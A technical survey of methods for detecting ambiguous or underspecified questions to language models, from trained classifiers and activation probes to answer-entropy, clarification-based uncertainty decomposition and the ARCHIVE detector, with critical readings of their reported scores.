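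It is hard to believe that nine out of ten questions in a test collection are underspecified. More likely, the classifier's error rates differ between collections, perhaps because it treats long questions that chain several facts differently from short ones. If so, no single correction works for all collections, and someone would have to label a sample from each by hand. Still, the classifier flags a good share of these questions as underspecified, and the example about the richest club confirms that some of those flags are correct.

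### Rewriting the flagged questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. This alone doesn't show that the missing detail caused the errors, because flagged questions may also be about more obscure facts. Huang and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the flagged questions to be fully specified, then had the other model answer the rewrites. The scores below are F1 scores for the word overlap between an answer and the stored answer.

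| Collection | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, most of them by 9 to 20 points. The exception is Gemini on TriviaQA, and even there the rewrites did better when a language model judged whether the answers were correct. But the rewriting model received the stored answer along with the classifier's reasoning, and its instructions were to produce a question that this answer settles "without dispute". Huang and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper bound on what rewriting can do, since no one who rewrites a real user's question knows the answer in advance.

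Access to the answers could also have raised scores by putting hints in the rewrites, apart from any underspecification they fixed. Huang and colleagues found little word overlap between rewrites and answers on average, though rewriting did increase it. This check misses hints phrased in different words. For example, a rewrite that asked for the English club with owners from Abu Dhabi would give away "Manchester City" without sharing a word with it. The study lacks a control in which the same model, with the same access to answers, rewrites fully specified questions. If scores on those had also risen, part of the gain would come from hints.

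Some stored answers are odd. One HotpotQA question asks for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals, and its stored answer is "Operation Neptune", the naval part of the Normandy landings. Huang and colleagues count GPT-4o's different answer as an error on an underspecified question. To make "Operation Neptune" correct, a rewriter has to change the question to fit a doubtful answer. The experiment supports the claim that unclear wording lowers test scores, but the size of the gain from rewriting remains uncertain.

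### Prompted detection on newer models

Few results exist for prompted detection with 2026 models, and the results for 2025 models don't measure false alarms well. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that four 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the types of ambiguity in business tasks with a precision of 0.83 to 0.96. Every task contained three planted ambiguities and the models had to name exactly three, so the study didn't test whether they would flag a clear task as ambiguous.

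*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) describes a classifier built on GPT-5 for queries about tables of data. Its prompt defines what counts as a gap in a query. For example, a query with no date passes if a reader would assume it refers to the most recent data. This is a sensible default, but a model asked only for a judgement might not apply it. Experts checked the classifier by correcting its labels instead of labelling the queries from scratch, which tends to favour the classifier.

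In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) of IBM asked several models whether the last question of a conversation needed clarification, and included retrieved documents about half the time. Their dataset, ClariEdge, has three kinds of question. Some are ambiguous, such as a question about the rewards of "this credit card" after the conversation has mentioned two cards. Others are easy and clear, such as one about the capital of France. The hard clear questions only look ambiguous. For example, a user who has said that they work in the Northeast division asks when the services of "this division" are available.

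The test set has 104 ambiguous, 200 easy clear and 79 hard clear questions. The table gives the share that each detector labelled correctly.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Easy clear | Hard clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |

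GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, rarely missed an ambiguous question, but it also flagged 96 of the 279 clear ones. About half of its flags were therefore wrong, and its overall accuracy was about the same as the 72.8% a program would get by never flagging anything. GPT-4o had the opposite bias and missed more than half of the ambiguous questions. All the prompted models received the same instructions, so the newer model flags questions much more readily but is not clearly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. These questions come from conversations, so the result may not carry over to single questions without context.

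### Training a classifier on labelled questions

A trained classifier learns its designers' definition of "ambiguous" from labelled questions, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. He et al. trained Granite-4.1-3B, an IBM model with three billion parameters, on 3,509 examples using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy rose from 65% to 97%. The architecture stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training and not from a larger model.

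He and colleagues asked a large language model to write ambiguous questions, which people then reviewed. Many of the questions turned out to be answerable from the conversation, and these became the hard clear examples in the training data. When the researchers left them out, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply.

The 97% probably overstates how well the classifier recognises ambiguity. For the part of ClariEdge that comes with documents, annotators wrote the ambiguous questions separately and appended them to existing conversations, whereas the easy clear questions were real turns from such conversations. A classifier could learn to detect that the last question doesn't follow from the rest. The trained Granite model made no errors on this part, which is suspicious for a task on which people disagree. The conversations without documents offer a fairer comparison, because the same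 process produced both the ambiguous questions and the hard clear ones, and only the human reviewers' verdict separates them. On these conversations, the model flagged 84.5% of the ambiguous questions and passed 96.2% of the hard clear ones.

Those scores are still high, but they depend on where the reviewers drew the boundary. Two of the researchers labelled 80 test questions and disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard clear ones. He and colleagues also tested a related model on banking and telecommunications, two subjects absent from the training data, and it still outperformed the prompted models. These new questions came from a collection whose method He and colleagues had followed to write their own ambiguous questions. The result therefore shows transfer to new subjects but not to questions made in a different way.

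A trained classifier works best when the problem is visible in the question's wording. Lee and colleagues use one as the first stage of their detector, and it recognises fragments such as "what is the" almost perfectly. For well-formed questions whose second meaning depends on a fact outside the question, the detector generates answers and compares them.

### Reading the verdict from a model's activations

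A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Researchers usually call each position in the list a neuron. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, here the probability that a question is ambiguous. If a probe can separate ambiguous from clear questions, the activations carry information that distinguishes them, even if the model's output never mentions the ambiguity. The probe needs access to the activations, so outsiders can build one for an open model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

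Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, probed three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They averaged each model's layer 14 activations over all the words in a question. They trained a probe on these averages for 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each.

To find out which neurons matter, Zhang, Duan and colleagues ranked them by the size of the probe's weights and added random noise to the top ones. Adding noise to just one neuron in Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, or three in LLaMA 3.1 8B, sharply reduced accuracy. They then trained new probes on only these neurons.

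| Model | Neurons | AmbigQA, all neurons | AmbigQA, selected only | SituatedQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, selected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Published prompts, including two from CLAMBER, reached only 47% to 60% on the same models and test questions. The selected neurons were identical for both datasets, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues report that a probe trained on one dataset works well on the other. The signal appears in early layers, with probe accuracy levelling off before the fifth. To check for false alarms, they ran the probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which they take to be mostly clear. The probes trained on AmbigQA classified between 89% and 98.5% of them as clear.

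If these numbers held for real questions, a probe would be the best detector in this section by a wide margin. They may not hold, because Zhang, Duan and colleagues used disambiguated rewrites of the ambiguous questions as their clear examples, rather than questions that annotators had found clear as typed. For instance, "Who was the president in 1989?" is ambiguous and "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" is clear. A rewrite usually contains extra words, so the probe may have learned to recognise added detail, or simply length, instead of ambiguity.

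Averaging over the words makes question length especially easy to detect. Models of this type often have a few neurons that take a very large, nearly constant value at the start of any input and stay small afterwards. If such a neuron has the value c at the start and roughly zero elsewhere, its average is c/6 over a six-word question and c/8, a quarter lower, over an eight-word rewrite. That neuron alone could separate short questions from longer ones. The same neuron would work for both datasets and from the early layers onwards, as Zhang, Duan and colleagues found. The TriviaQA check doesn't rule this out, because quiz questions tend to be long and a probe that measured length would pass most of them.

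Zhang, Duan and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by changing their activations. For ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly, they shifted the selected neurons towards the values seen when the model declined to answer. On AmbigQA, LLaMA 3.1 then abstained on 52% of these questions, compared with 18% for Mistral and 13% for Gemma. The neurons clearly influence the output, but the shift was derived by comparing abstentions with direct answers, and some of the new responses have little to do with ambiguity. For example, when asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, the modified Gemma replied that it had no access to real-time information.

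There is some evidence that models treat different kinds of unclear questions differently. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) describes probes of sentences with invented words such as "structalade", followed by a word that either settles which meaning applies or only makes the meaning more specific. The results suggest that a model may need to resolve an ambiguity but can leave a general word general, though the paper also gives another possible explanation, that the specific words were too similar to the general ones for the probe to detect a change. If the difference is real, a probe trained on ambiguous questions could miss underspecified ones, or the reverse. The successful transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA is only weak evidence against this possibility, because both sets pair a question with a longer rewrite of itself.

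A better test would use the thousands of AmbigQA questions that annotators labelled clear without rewriting them. They come from the same Google searches as the ambiguous ones, so a probe could not separate the two groups by detecting added detail. Their labels have the errors described in the previous section, so a probe that scored 95% on them would be suspect.

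## Detectors that compare a model's answers

A detector that has a model answer a question several times and compares the results can find ambiguity that isn't apparent from the wording. A model asked repeatedly on which day the Harry Potter film came out may sometimes answer 4 November and sometimes 16 November, which suggests that the film has two release dates. This method takes more computation than only reading the question, because it needs several answers for each one. It also requires that the model has learned the facts behind each reading or is given documents that contain them.

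### Answer entropy

The detector first samples a number of answers, often ten, from a language model. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters each choice of word, above zero so that the answers can differ. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Tbilisi" and "The capital is Tbilisi" count as one. Finally, it measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy in bits is

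H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. An even split between two groups gives 1 bit, and a split of eight to two gives 0.72 bits. The detector flags a question when the entropy of its answers exceeds a threshold chosen using labelled examples.

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used two simpler measures on Google's PaLM model. Sampling repetition is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's answer at temperature zero. Sampling diversity is 1 minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples. Five answers of "Tbilisi" and five of "Atlanta" give a repetition of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.8. Despite its name, diversity falls as the answers become more varied, so a low value on either measure might indicate an ambiguous question.

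On AmbigQA questions, repetition was a better guide to whether PaLM's answer was correct than the probability PaLM assigned to it. Cole and colleagues accepted the answer to any of the listed readings, and repetition separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the probability. If PaLM had to be right on 80% of the questions it answered, it could answer 26% of all the questions using repetition and 17% using the probability.

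None of the methods tested was much use for predicting whether a question was ambiguous. The methods were counting disagreements and distinct answers, asking the model directly for a verdict, and checking whether it spelled out an interpretation before answering. The best method was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. None raised precision above the 53% that a detector would get by flagging every question.

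The two results are compatible, because a model can be consistent and correct on an ambiguous question. If it has learned only about the cinema release of the Harry Potter film, it will answer 16 November ten times. The answers are identical and correct for one reading, so the detector has no sign that the question could also mean the premiere. Cole and colleagues offer a different explanation, that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous and the label depends on who interprets them. "Where is the World Cup going to be?" usually means the host country, but a fan who lives there may want the host cities. That may account for some of the failure, though detectors that use the same kind of labels have since done better.

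### Why the spread of answers misleads

A model's answers to a question can vary because the question has several readings or because the model doesn't know the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues, in *Semantic Volume*, call the first source external uncertainty and the second internal uncertainty. A model that half remembers someone's birth year might answer 1871 five times and 1872 five times. The entropy of these answers is 1 bit, the same as for a question with two equally likely readings that have different answers.

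Compatible answers also cause false alarms. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Tbilisi" five times and "Atlanta" five times, and "Where is the Colosseum?" with "Rome" five times and "Italy" five times. Both sets of answers have an entropy of 1 bit, so no entropy threshold can flag one question without flagging the other. Under the definition of Lee and colleagues, only the first needs a clarifying question, because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be right under one interpretation.

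Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the errors that occur when the model doesn't know the answer. They gave the model passages containing the answers and repeatedly asked it to list all plausible answers rather than give just one. The detector then counted how often each answer appeared across the lists. In one of their examples, the passages mention both a 2016 Eurovision song by Dami Im and a 1966 album by Simon & Garfunkel, so the model should list both artists when asked for the original artist of "Sound of Silence".

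Wrong answers still raised the entropy. Asked who sang "Climb Ev'ry Mountain" in the film of *The Sound of Music*, the model included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song, among its answers, and the entropy threshold flagged the question as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues count this as a false alarm caused by the model's mistakes. But the question does have two defensible answers, because the actress who plays the Mother Abbess didn't do her own singing.

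Shi and colleagues' remedy assumes that wrong answers tend to be rare. They discarded answers that appeared only a few times, using several cut-offs, and recalculated the entropy at each one. They then fed the results to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They had only six labelled questions for training, so they repeatedly had the model answer one of the six with a shuffled selection of the others as worked examples, which produced up to 720 sets of answers.

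The table shows the accuracy of these methods with LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from 2023, on ASQA, on Abg-CoQA, and on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial reports. The last row is for RoBERTa, a text classifier trained on each dataset's full set of labels.

| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling repetition | 51.6% | 54.6% | 51.6% |
| Entropy threshold | 61.6% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
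| Random forest, six labelled questions | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |
| RoBERTa, full training set | 73.1% | 73.3% | 75.1% |

The forest beats the entropy threshold on all three datasets, but its results on ASQA are weaker than they appear. Shi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 25.4% and a false negative rate of 10.1% for the forest, against 32.1% and 7.0% for the entropy threshold. For each method, the two rates add up to roughly its total error on ASQA, so they seem to be shares of all questions. Random guessing had a precision of 57.6%, so about 58% of the questions are ambiguous and 42% are clear. That would mean the forest flagged about 60% of the clear questions as ambiguous, and the entropy threshold about 76%.

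The forest's accuracy also depends on having the right passages. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with the top three results of an automatic search, accuracy on ASQA fell from 64.6% to 58.6%. F1 on the ambiguous class fell by less than two points, to 72.4%, but flagging every question as ambiguous would score about 73% at this base rate. The small drop in F1 is therefore weak support for their claim that the method copes well with noisy documents.

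### Clarifying the question before answering it

The spread of a model's answers doesn't show what caused it, but changing the question can provide more evidence. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, add clarifications to the question and check whether the answers change. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification states that "this country" means the US, and others name other countries. The model answers the question several times with each clarification, and the detector compares the resulting sets of answers.

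Let Y be the answer and C the clarification. The total entropy of the answers, pooled over all clarifications, splits into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)].

The last term is the average entropy that remains when the model answers a clarified question. The mutual information, I(Y; C), is how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if the model gives the same spread of answers whatever the clarification, and large if each clarification leads to a different answer. Hou and colleagues use it as their measure of ambiguity.

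This measure separates the two questions that entropy could not. The question about the capital of Georgia can be clarified to mean the country or the US state. The model gives a single answer to each clarified version, so no entropy remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. The question about the Colosseum needs no clarification, so every version of it produces the same mix of "Rome" and "Italy". The whole bit of entropy remains, and the mutual information is 0.

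The result depends on the program that writes the clarifications. If it produced "in which city?" and "in which country?" for the Colosseum, the answers would differ between versions and the measure would again be 1 bit. If it had no information that Georgia is also a US state, it would write no clarification for that reading and the measure would be 0. Detecting ambiguity by comparing answers in this way therefore depends partly on listing the right readings.

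The design came from an older technique, deep ensembles. Researchers train several models on the same task, treat disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance, and attribute the uncertainty within each model to the question. Training many large language models would be very expensive, so Hou and colleagues imitated an ensemble by giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples. On AmbigQA, the measure meant to capture ambiguity was barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. This led them to vary the question and keep the model fixed.

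### Separating ambiguity from chance

Hou and colleagues suggest that the entropy remaining after clarification can be read as the model's ignorance, provided that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that the outcome may be random even when the question is perfectly clear. Nobody can improve a model's prediction of a fair coin toss by teaching it more facts. They therefore split uncertainty into three parts:

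H(q) = E[H(q_z,θ)] + E[KL(q_z,θ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)].

In the formula, z is a reading of the question and θ is one model in a group of models. The distribution of answers that model θ gives under reading z is q_z,θ. Averaging q_z,θ over the readings gives q_θ, and averaging over the models as well gives q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a log₂(a/b), measures how far distribution a is from distribution b and is zero when the two are identical.

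The first term is residual uncertainty, the entropy left when both the reading and the model are fixed. The second is specification uncertainty, which measures how much the answers depend on the reading. Vashurin and colleagues use this term to detect underspecified questions. The third, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the models disagree. With a single model, the third term is zero and the formula reduces to the one from Hou and colleagues.

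| Case | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings, each with a certain answer | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| A fair coin toss | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Two models, each certain of a different birth year | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| In what year did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out? (film or novel) | 0.5 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In the first case, the answer distribution is (1, 0) under one reading and (0, 1) under the other, and their average is (½, ½). Each distribution diverges from the average by log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, so specification uncertainty is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is zero. The coin toss has only one reading, so the divergence is zero, and the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit.

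The Harry Potter case assumes a single model that gives the film and the novel equal probability. For the film it always answers 2001, and for the novel it answers 1997 or 1998 equally often. Its pooled answers are therefore 2001 half of the time and each of the other years a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. One bit comes from the choice between film and novel. The remaining half bit comes from another ambiguity, although it looks like ignorance or chance. The British edition appeared in 1997 under a slightly different title, and the American edition followed in 1998. Uncertainty caused by any reading missing from the list is counted in the residual term.

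A model's ignorance can also count as residual uncertainty, along with the coin toss. This happens when a single model alternates between two birth years, because there is no second model to disagree with it. It hardly matters for ambiguity detection, which needs only the specification term, but the other two terms may not measure what their names suggest.

Distinguishing chance from ambiguity is important for an oracle AI that makes forecasts. A carefully written question about a close election has one reading, but a good forecaster would still give both candidates a substantial chance. A filter based on total entropy would reject such questions however well they were specified, while a filter based on specification uncertainty would accept them.

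Vashurin and colleagues also show that specification uncertainty cannot be measured from answers to the original question alone. The questions about the coin toss and the capital of Georgia can produce identical distributions over two answers, but only the uncertainty about Georgia disappears when the asker explains what they meant. Telling the two apart requires outside information about what the asker could have meant. To get it, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, write five clarifications for each question.

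### How well specification uncertainty works

Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on two sets of text questions. The first has 1,971 AmbigQA questions, 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear. The second pairs 1,000 questions with a passage, once intact and once with the words containing the key information deleted, and the method must recognise the damaged passages. Three groups of open models supplied the answers. Two groups were copies of small Google models, Gemma E2B and Gemma E4B, fine-tuned on AmbigQA, and the third contained four different models. The table compares the AUROC of specification uncertainty with that of total uncertainty measured without clarifications.

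| Models | AmbigQA, specification | AmbigQA, total | Damaged passages, specification | Damaged passages, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Four different models | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

On AmbigQA, total uncertainty did no better than guessing, which agrees with what Cole and colleagues found with PaLM three years earlier. Clarifications raised the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.67, so they provide a signal that the spread of answers alone lacks.

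The scores are higher on damaged passages, at 0.77 to 0.79, but total uncertainty does nearly as well. A model that can't find the answer in its passage guesses, and the guesses vary, so ordinary entropy is high even without clarifications. The damaged passages therefore test whether a detector can identify missing evidence, and a high score on them doesn't show much about how well it identifies questions with two readings. Vashurin and colleagues also had a speech program read the passages aloud and got a similar result, 0.77 for specification uncertainty and 0.74 for total uncertainty.

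An AUROC of 0.67 is low for a filter. If the scores of ambiguous and clear questions followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would flag about 59% of the clear questions when set to catch 80% of the ambiguous ones. With an AUROC of 0.79, it would still flag about 38% of the clear questions.

Part of the weakness may be that specification uncertainty also rises when a model doesn't know the answer. Vashurin and colleagues tested how well each term predicts wrong answers to the 830 clear AmbigQA questions. The residual term was the better predictor for the two Gemma groups, as the theory suggests. For the four different models, however, specification uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the residual term and much better than it predicted ambiguity (0.60). A model that doesn't know the answer may make a new guess each time the wording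 changes, so its guesses for different clarifications look like answers to different readings.

### Comparing what users might mean

Intent-Sim, by Zhang and Choi, compares possible meanings of a question directly. According to Lee and colleagues, the language model first writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second program groups the replies that imply each other, and the detector computes the entropy of the groups. For "What is the capital of Georgia?", the clarifying question would ask whether the user means the country or the state, and the simulated users would give both replies. The model doesn't have to know either capital, so not knowing the answer affects the score less.

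Intent-Sim has a model write a clarifying question before establishing whether one is needed. Asked about the Colosseum, a model could write "Do you mean the city or the country?", which Lee and colleagues give as an example of an unnecessary question. Simulated users would then choose different replies, and the entropy would be high even though the original question needed no clarification.

Lee and colleagues compared Intent-Sim and several other detectors with their own, ARCHIVE. The table shows F1 scores with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on factual questions without supporting text. They tested on their QuireQA benchmark and on AmbigTriviaQA, which has 500 clear questions and 500 ambiguous ones. GPT-4o made the ambiguous ones by removing details from quiz questions. For instance, "Who directed *Back to the Future*?" became "Who directed that movie?"

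| Method | QuireQA, ambiguous | QuireQA, clear | AmbigTriviaQA, ambiguous | AmbigTriviaQA, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the top answer | 49.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Answer entropy | 49.7% | 2.4% | 66.8% | 6.8% |
| Intent-Sim | 48.7% | 15.9% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| Prompt defining the four QuireQA classes | 45.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 62.4% |
| ARCHIVE | 61.3% | 85.7% | 79.2% | 69.0% |

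The detector based on the frequency of the top answer flagged every question, so a program that flagged everything without reading the input would get the same scores. According to Lee and colleagues, the detector counted paraphrases as separate answers, so even clear questions seemed to have varied answers. The detector based on answer entropy flagged almost every question. The prompt for both methods asks for "all plausible responses", which may encourage a model to vary its answers to a clear question.

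Intent-Sim did much better on AmbigTriviaQA than on QuireQA, probably because a question like "Who directed that movie?" is visibly incomplete and simulated users will name different films. On QuireQA's factual questions, a second reading often depends on a fact, such as that there is a basketball player called Billy Preston. Intent-Sim flagged most of QuireQA's clear questions as ambiguous, and its F1 on the ambiguous class was slightly lower than if it had flagged every question.

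### How ARCHIVE works

ARCHIVE looks for conflict between answers instead of variety. It first runs the trained classifier for fragments described in the previous section. If the classifier's estimated probability exceeds a threshold, ARCHIVE returns the label "surface-detectable ambiguous" and stops without running a language model. Lee and colleagues call this early exit.

For all other questions, a language model lists plausible answers five times, writing each as a short sentence. ARCHIVE keeps the ten most frequent distinct sentences. When there are fewer than ten, which was always the case in QuireQA, it fills the remaining places by repeating sentences in proportion to their frequency.

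A second model, trained for natural language inference, then takes each ordered pair of sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten sentences form 90 ordered pairs, and the results go into a 10 × 10 grid with three probabilities in each cell. The diagonal cells, where a sentence would be compared with itself, are zero.

Lee and colleagues print ten sentences answering the question about the capital of Georgia, five naming Atlanta and five naming Tbilisi. A perfect inference model would label 50 of the 90 ordered pairs as contradictions. For the Colosseum question, five sentences name Rome, three name only Italy and two name only Europe, so no pair is a contradiction. Grouping the sentences by place gives an entropy of 1 bit for Georgia and 1.49 bits for the Colosseum, so entropy would rank the clear Colosseum question as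 more ambiguous.

ARCHIVE next adjusts the probabilities in the grid according to the question, using one weight for each of the three relations. A weight above 1 makes that relation's differences count for more. The adjustment is meant to help with questions such as a request for advice on organising a desk, where the sentences mostly neither imply nor contradict one another. Finally, a small neural network takes the adjusted grid and a numerical summary of the question as input and chooses one of three labels: knowledge-dependent ambiguous, closed unambiguous or open unambiguous.

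Language models also make up answers, and an invented answer contradicts the true ones. To make ARCHIVE less sensitive to this, Lee and colleagues replaced one of the repeated sentences with a false one during training and penalised the network if its prediction changed. For example, a false sentence might say that *The Simpsons* began as a half-hour show in December 1990 instead of December 1989. A single false sentence among nine that agree creates 18 contradictory pairs, all in one row and one column of the grid. When two readings of the question are both well represented among the sentences, contradictions cover much more of the grid.

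A network that has learned to ignore a single contradicting answer may also ignore a genuine but less familiar reading of a question. For example, a model that has seen far more text about the American state than the country might list Atlanta in nine sentences and Tbilisi in one. The grid then has the same 18 contradictions in one row and one column as the grid with a false answer. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the network ignores a genuine reading.

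### What ARCHIVE catches and misses

ARCHIVE had the highest F1 on both classes in both test sets, but F1 does not directly show how often a detector makes each kind of error. Those rates can be estimated for the factual QuireQA questions. The detector that flagged every question had an F1 of 49.7%, which means that 33% of the questions, or about 72 of 218, were ambiguous. At this base rate, ARCHIVE's F1 scores of 61.3% on the ambiguous class and 85.7% on the clear class imply that it missed about half of the ambiguous questions (a recall of about 50%) and wrongly flagged about 7% of the clear ones (a specificity of about 93%). These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

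On AmbigTriviaQA, the same calculation gives a recall of about 95% but a specificity of only about 55%. Recall is high because many of the ambiguous questions obviously lack a detail. The detector also wrongly flags almost half of the clear questions. A 14-billion-parameter model without documents probably doesn't know the answers to many of them, and several wrong answers contradict each other just as Tbilisi and Atlanta do. Training with one false sentence wouldn't prepare the network for a set of answers that are mostly guesses. If this explains the false alarms, detectors that look for conflict mistake a model's ignorance for ambiguity, as those that measure entropy do.

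The scores are much higher on the full QuireQA test set, when Lee and colleagues supply hand-picked passages for the questions that have them. ARCHIVE reaches an F1 of 89.1% on the ambiguous class and 89.9% on the clear class.

| QuireQA class | F1 |
|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguous | 99.8% |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguous | 65.9% |
| Closed unambiguous | 81.7% |
| Open unambiguous | 94.8% |

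Two thirds of the ambiguous questions are visibly defective, and ARCHIVE identifies nearly all of these by early exit, without comparing answers. Detectors that compare answers are meant for questions whose second reading depends on outside knowledge, and on those ARCHIVE's F1 is 66% even when it is given the right passages.

Comparing the answers also adds less to ARCHIVE's overall score than its design suggests. When Lee and colleagues removed the grid and gave the final network only the question, F1 fell from 89.1% to 87.6% on the ambiguous class and from 89.9% to 85.5% on the clear class. The network can evidently classify most questions correctly from the question alone, perhaps partly by recognising which collection it came from. A plain prompt that defines the four classes and gives one example of each also came close to ARCHIVE, with F1 scores of 86.7% on the ambiguous class and 88.2%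 on the clear class, but it took 2.13 seconds per question, compared with 0.13 for ARCHIVE.

Supplied passages probably help detection, but the published figures don't show by how much, because the tests with and without passages seem to use different sets of questions. On the factual questions, ARCHIVE's F1 for the ambiguous class rises from 61% without passages to 77% with them. The F1 of the detector based on the frequency of the top answer also rises, from 50% to 65%, even though it flagged nearly every question in both settings. Its score would have barely changed if the questions had been the same.

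Lee and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the inference model. Deciding whether two answers conflict often takes knowledge of the things they describe, which a model trained to compare sentences may lack. Their question "What does Billy Preston play?" has the answers "piano", for the musician, and "basketball", for the athlete. The sentences "Billy Preston plays the piano" and "Billy Preston plays basketball" don't contradict each other, since one person could do both. Seeing the conflict requires knowing that they are about two different men. An inference model with more knowledge might detect such cases.

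Generating the answers with a stronger language model could also help. Lee and colleagues ran ARCHIVE only with Qwen2.5-14B and the older LLaMA-2-7B, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. A more knowledgeable model would list more of the true readings and invent fewer false answers, but it would not change how the detector handles a question whose answer nobody yet knows. If asked who will win next year's election, a model may list several candidates, and sentences naming different winners contradict each other. ARCHIVE has no separate category for chance, and QuireQA leaves out questions about future events such as the next Olympics, so scores on QuireQA don't show how the detector would handle a well-specified one.

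## Listing the readings of a question

A list of possible readings helps the asker repair the question, unlike the label or score that the detectors described so far return. For example, someone who sees the Harry Potter question rewritten once for the London premiere and once for the cinema release can submit the version they meant. The list also shows whether the question is ambiguous, and a person can check each reading by looking up the date, which they can't do with a score of 0.7.

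Checking that no reading is missing is much harder. Two annotators searching separately for AmbigQA often returned different answers, but comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of readings. If each annotator finds three readings and two appear on both lists, the second has found two of the first's three, so perhaps each finds about two thirds of all the readings. That puts the total at 4.5, of which they have found four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate assumes that every reading is equally easy to find, so it is too low when some are obscure, and obscure readings are the most likely to be missing.

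Missing one reading of a question can also cause a program to miss others. *MARCH* (2025), a study of questions that take several steps to answer, gives an example containing the words "Mustang" and "pickup". A Mustang can be a guitar, and only a program that considers this reading can detect that "pickup" is ambiguous too.

### Early methods

AmbigQA (Min et al., 2020) introduced the first program to produce lists of readings, as a baseline. The program retrieved 100 passages, ranked them by relevance, and gave BART, a text-generating model, as much of the top-ranked text as would fit in its input. BART then generated a sequence of answers, with no number fixed in advance. A second BART model wrote a disambiguated question for each answer. Its input also included the other answers, because each question had to fit only its own answer.

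Complete lists were scarce, so Min and colleagues also used the questions in NQ-Open that have only one stored answer. They trained several copies of the model on the complete lists, gave each copy a question with its stored answer as the start of a list, and let it continue. If more than half of the copies added the same further answer, they added it to the list. If no copy added anything, they treated the stored answer as the whole list. Agreement between copies is reasonable evidence for an extra answer, but the lack of any additions is weaker evidence that a list is complete, since models trained on the same data probably fail to produce answers for the same readings.

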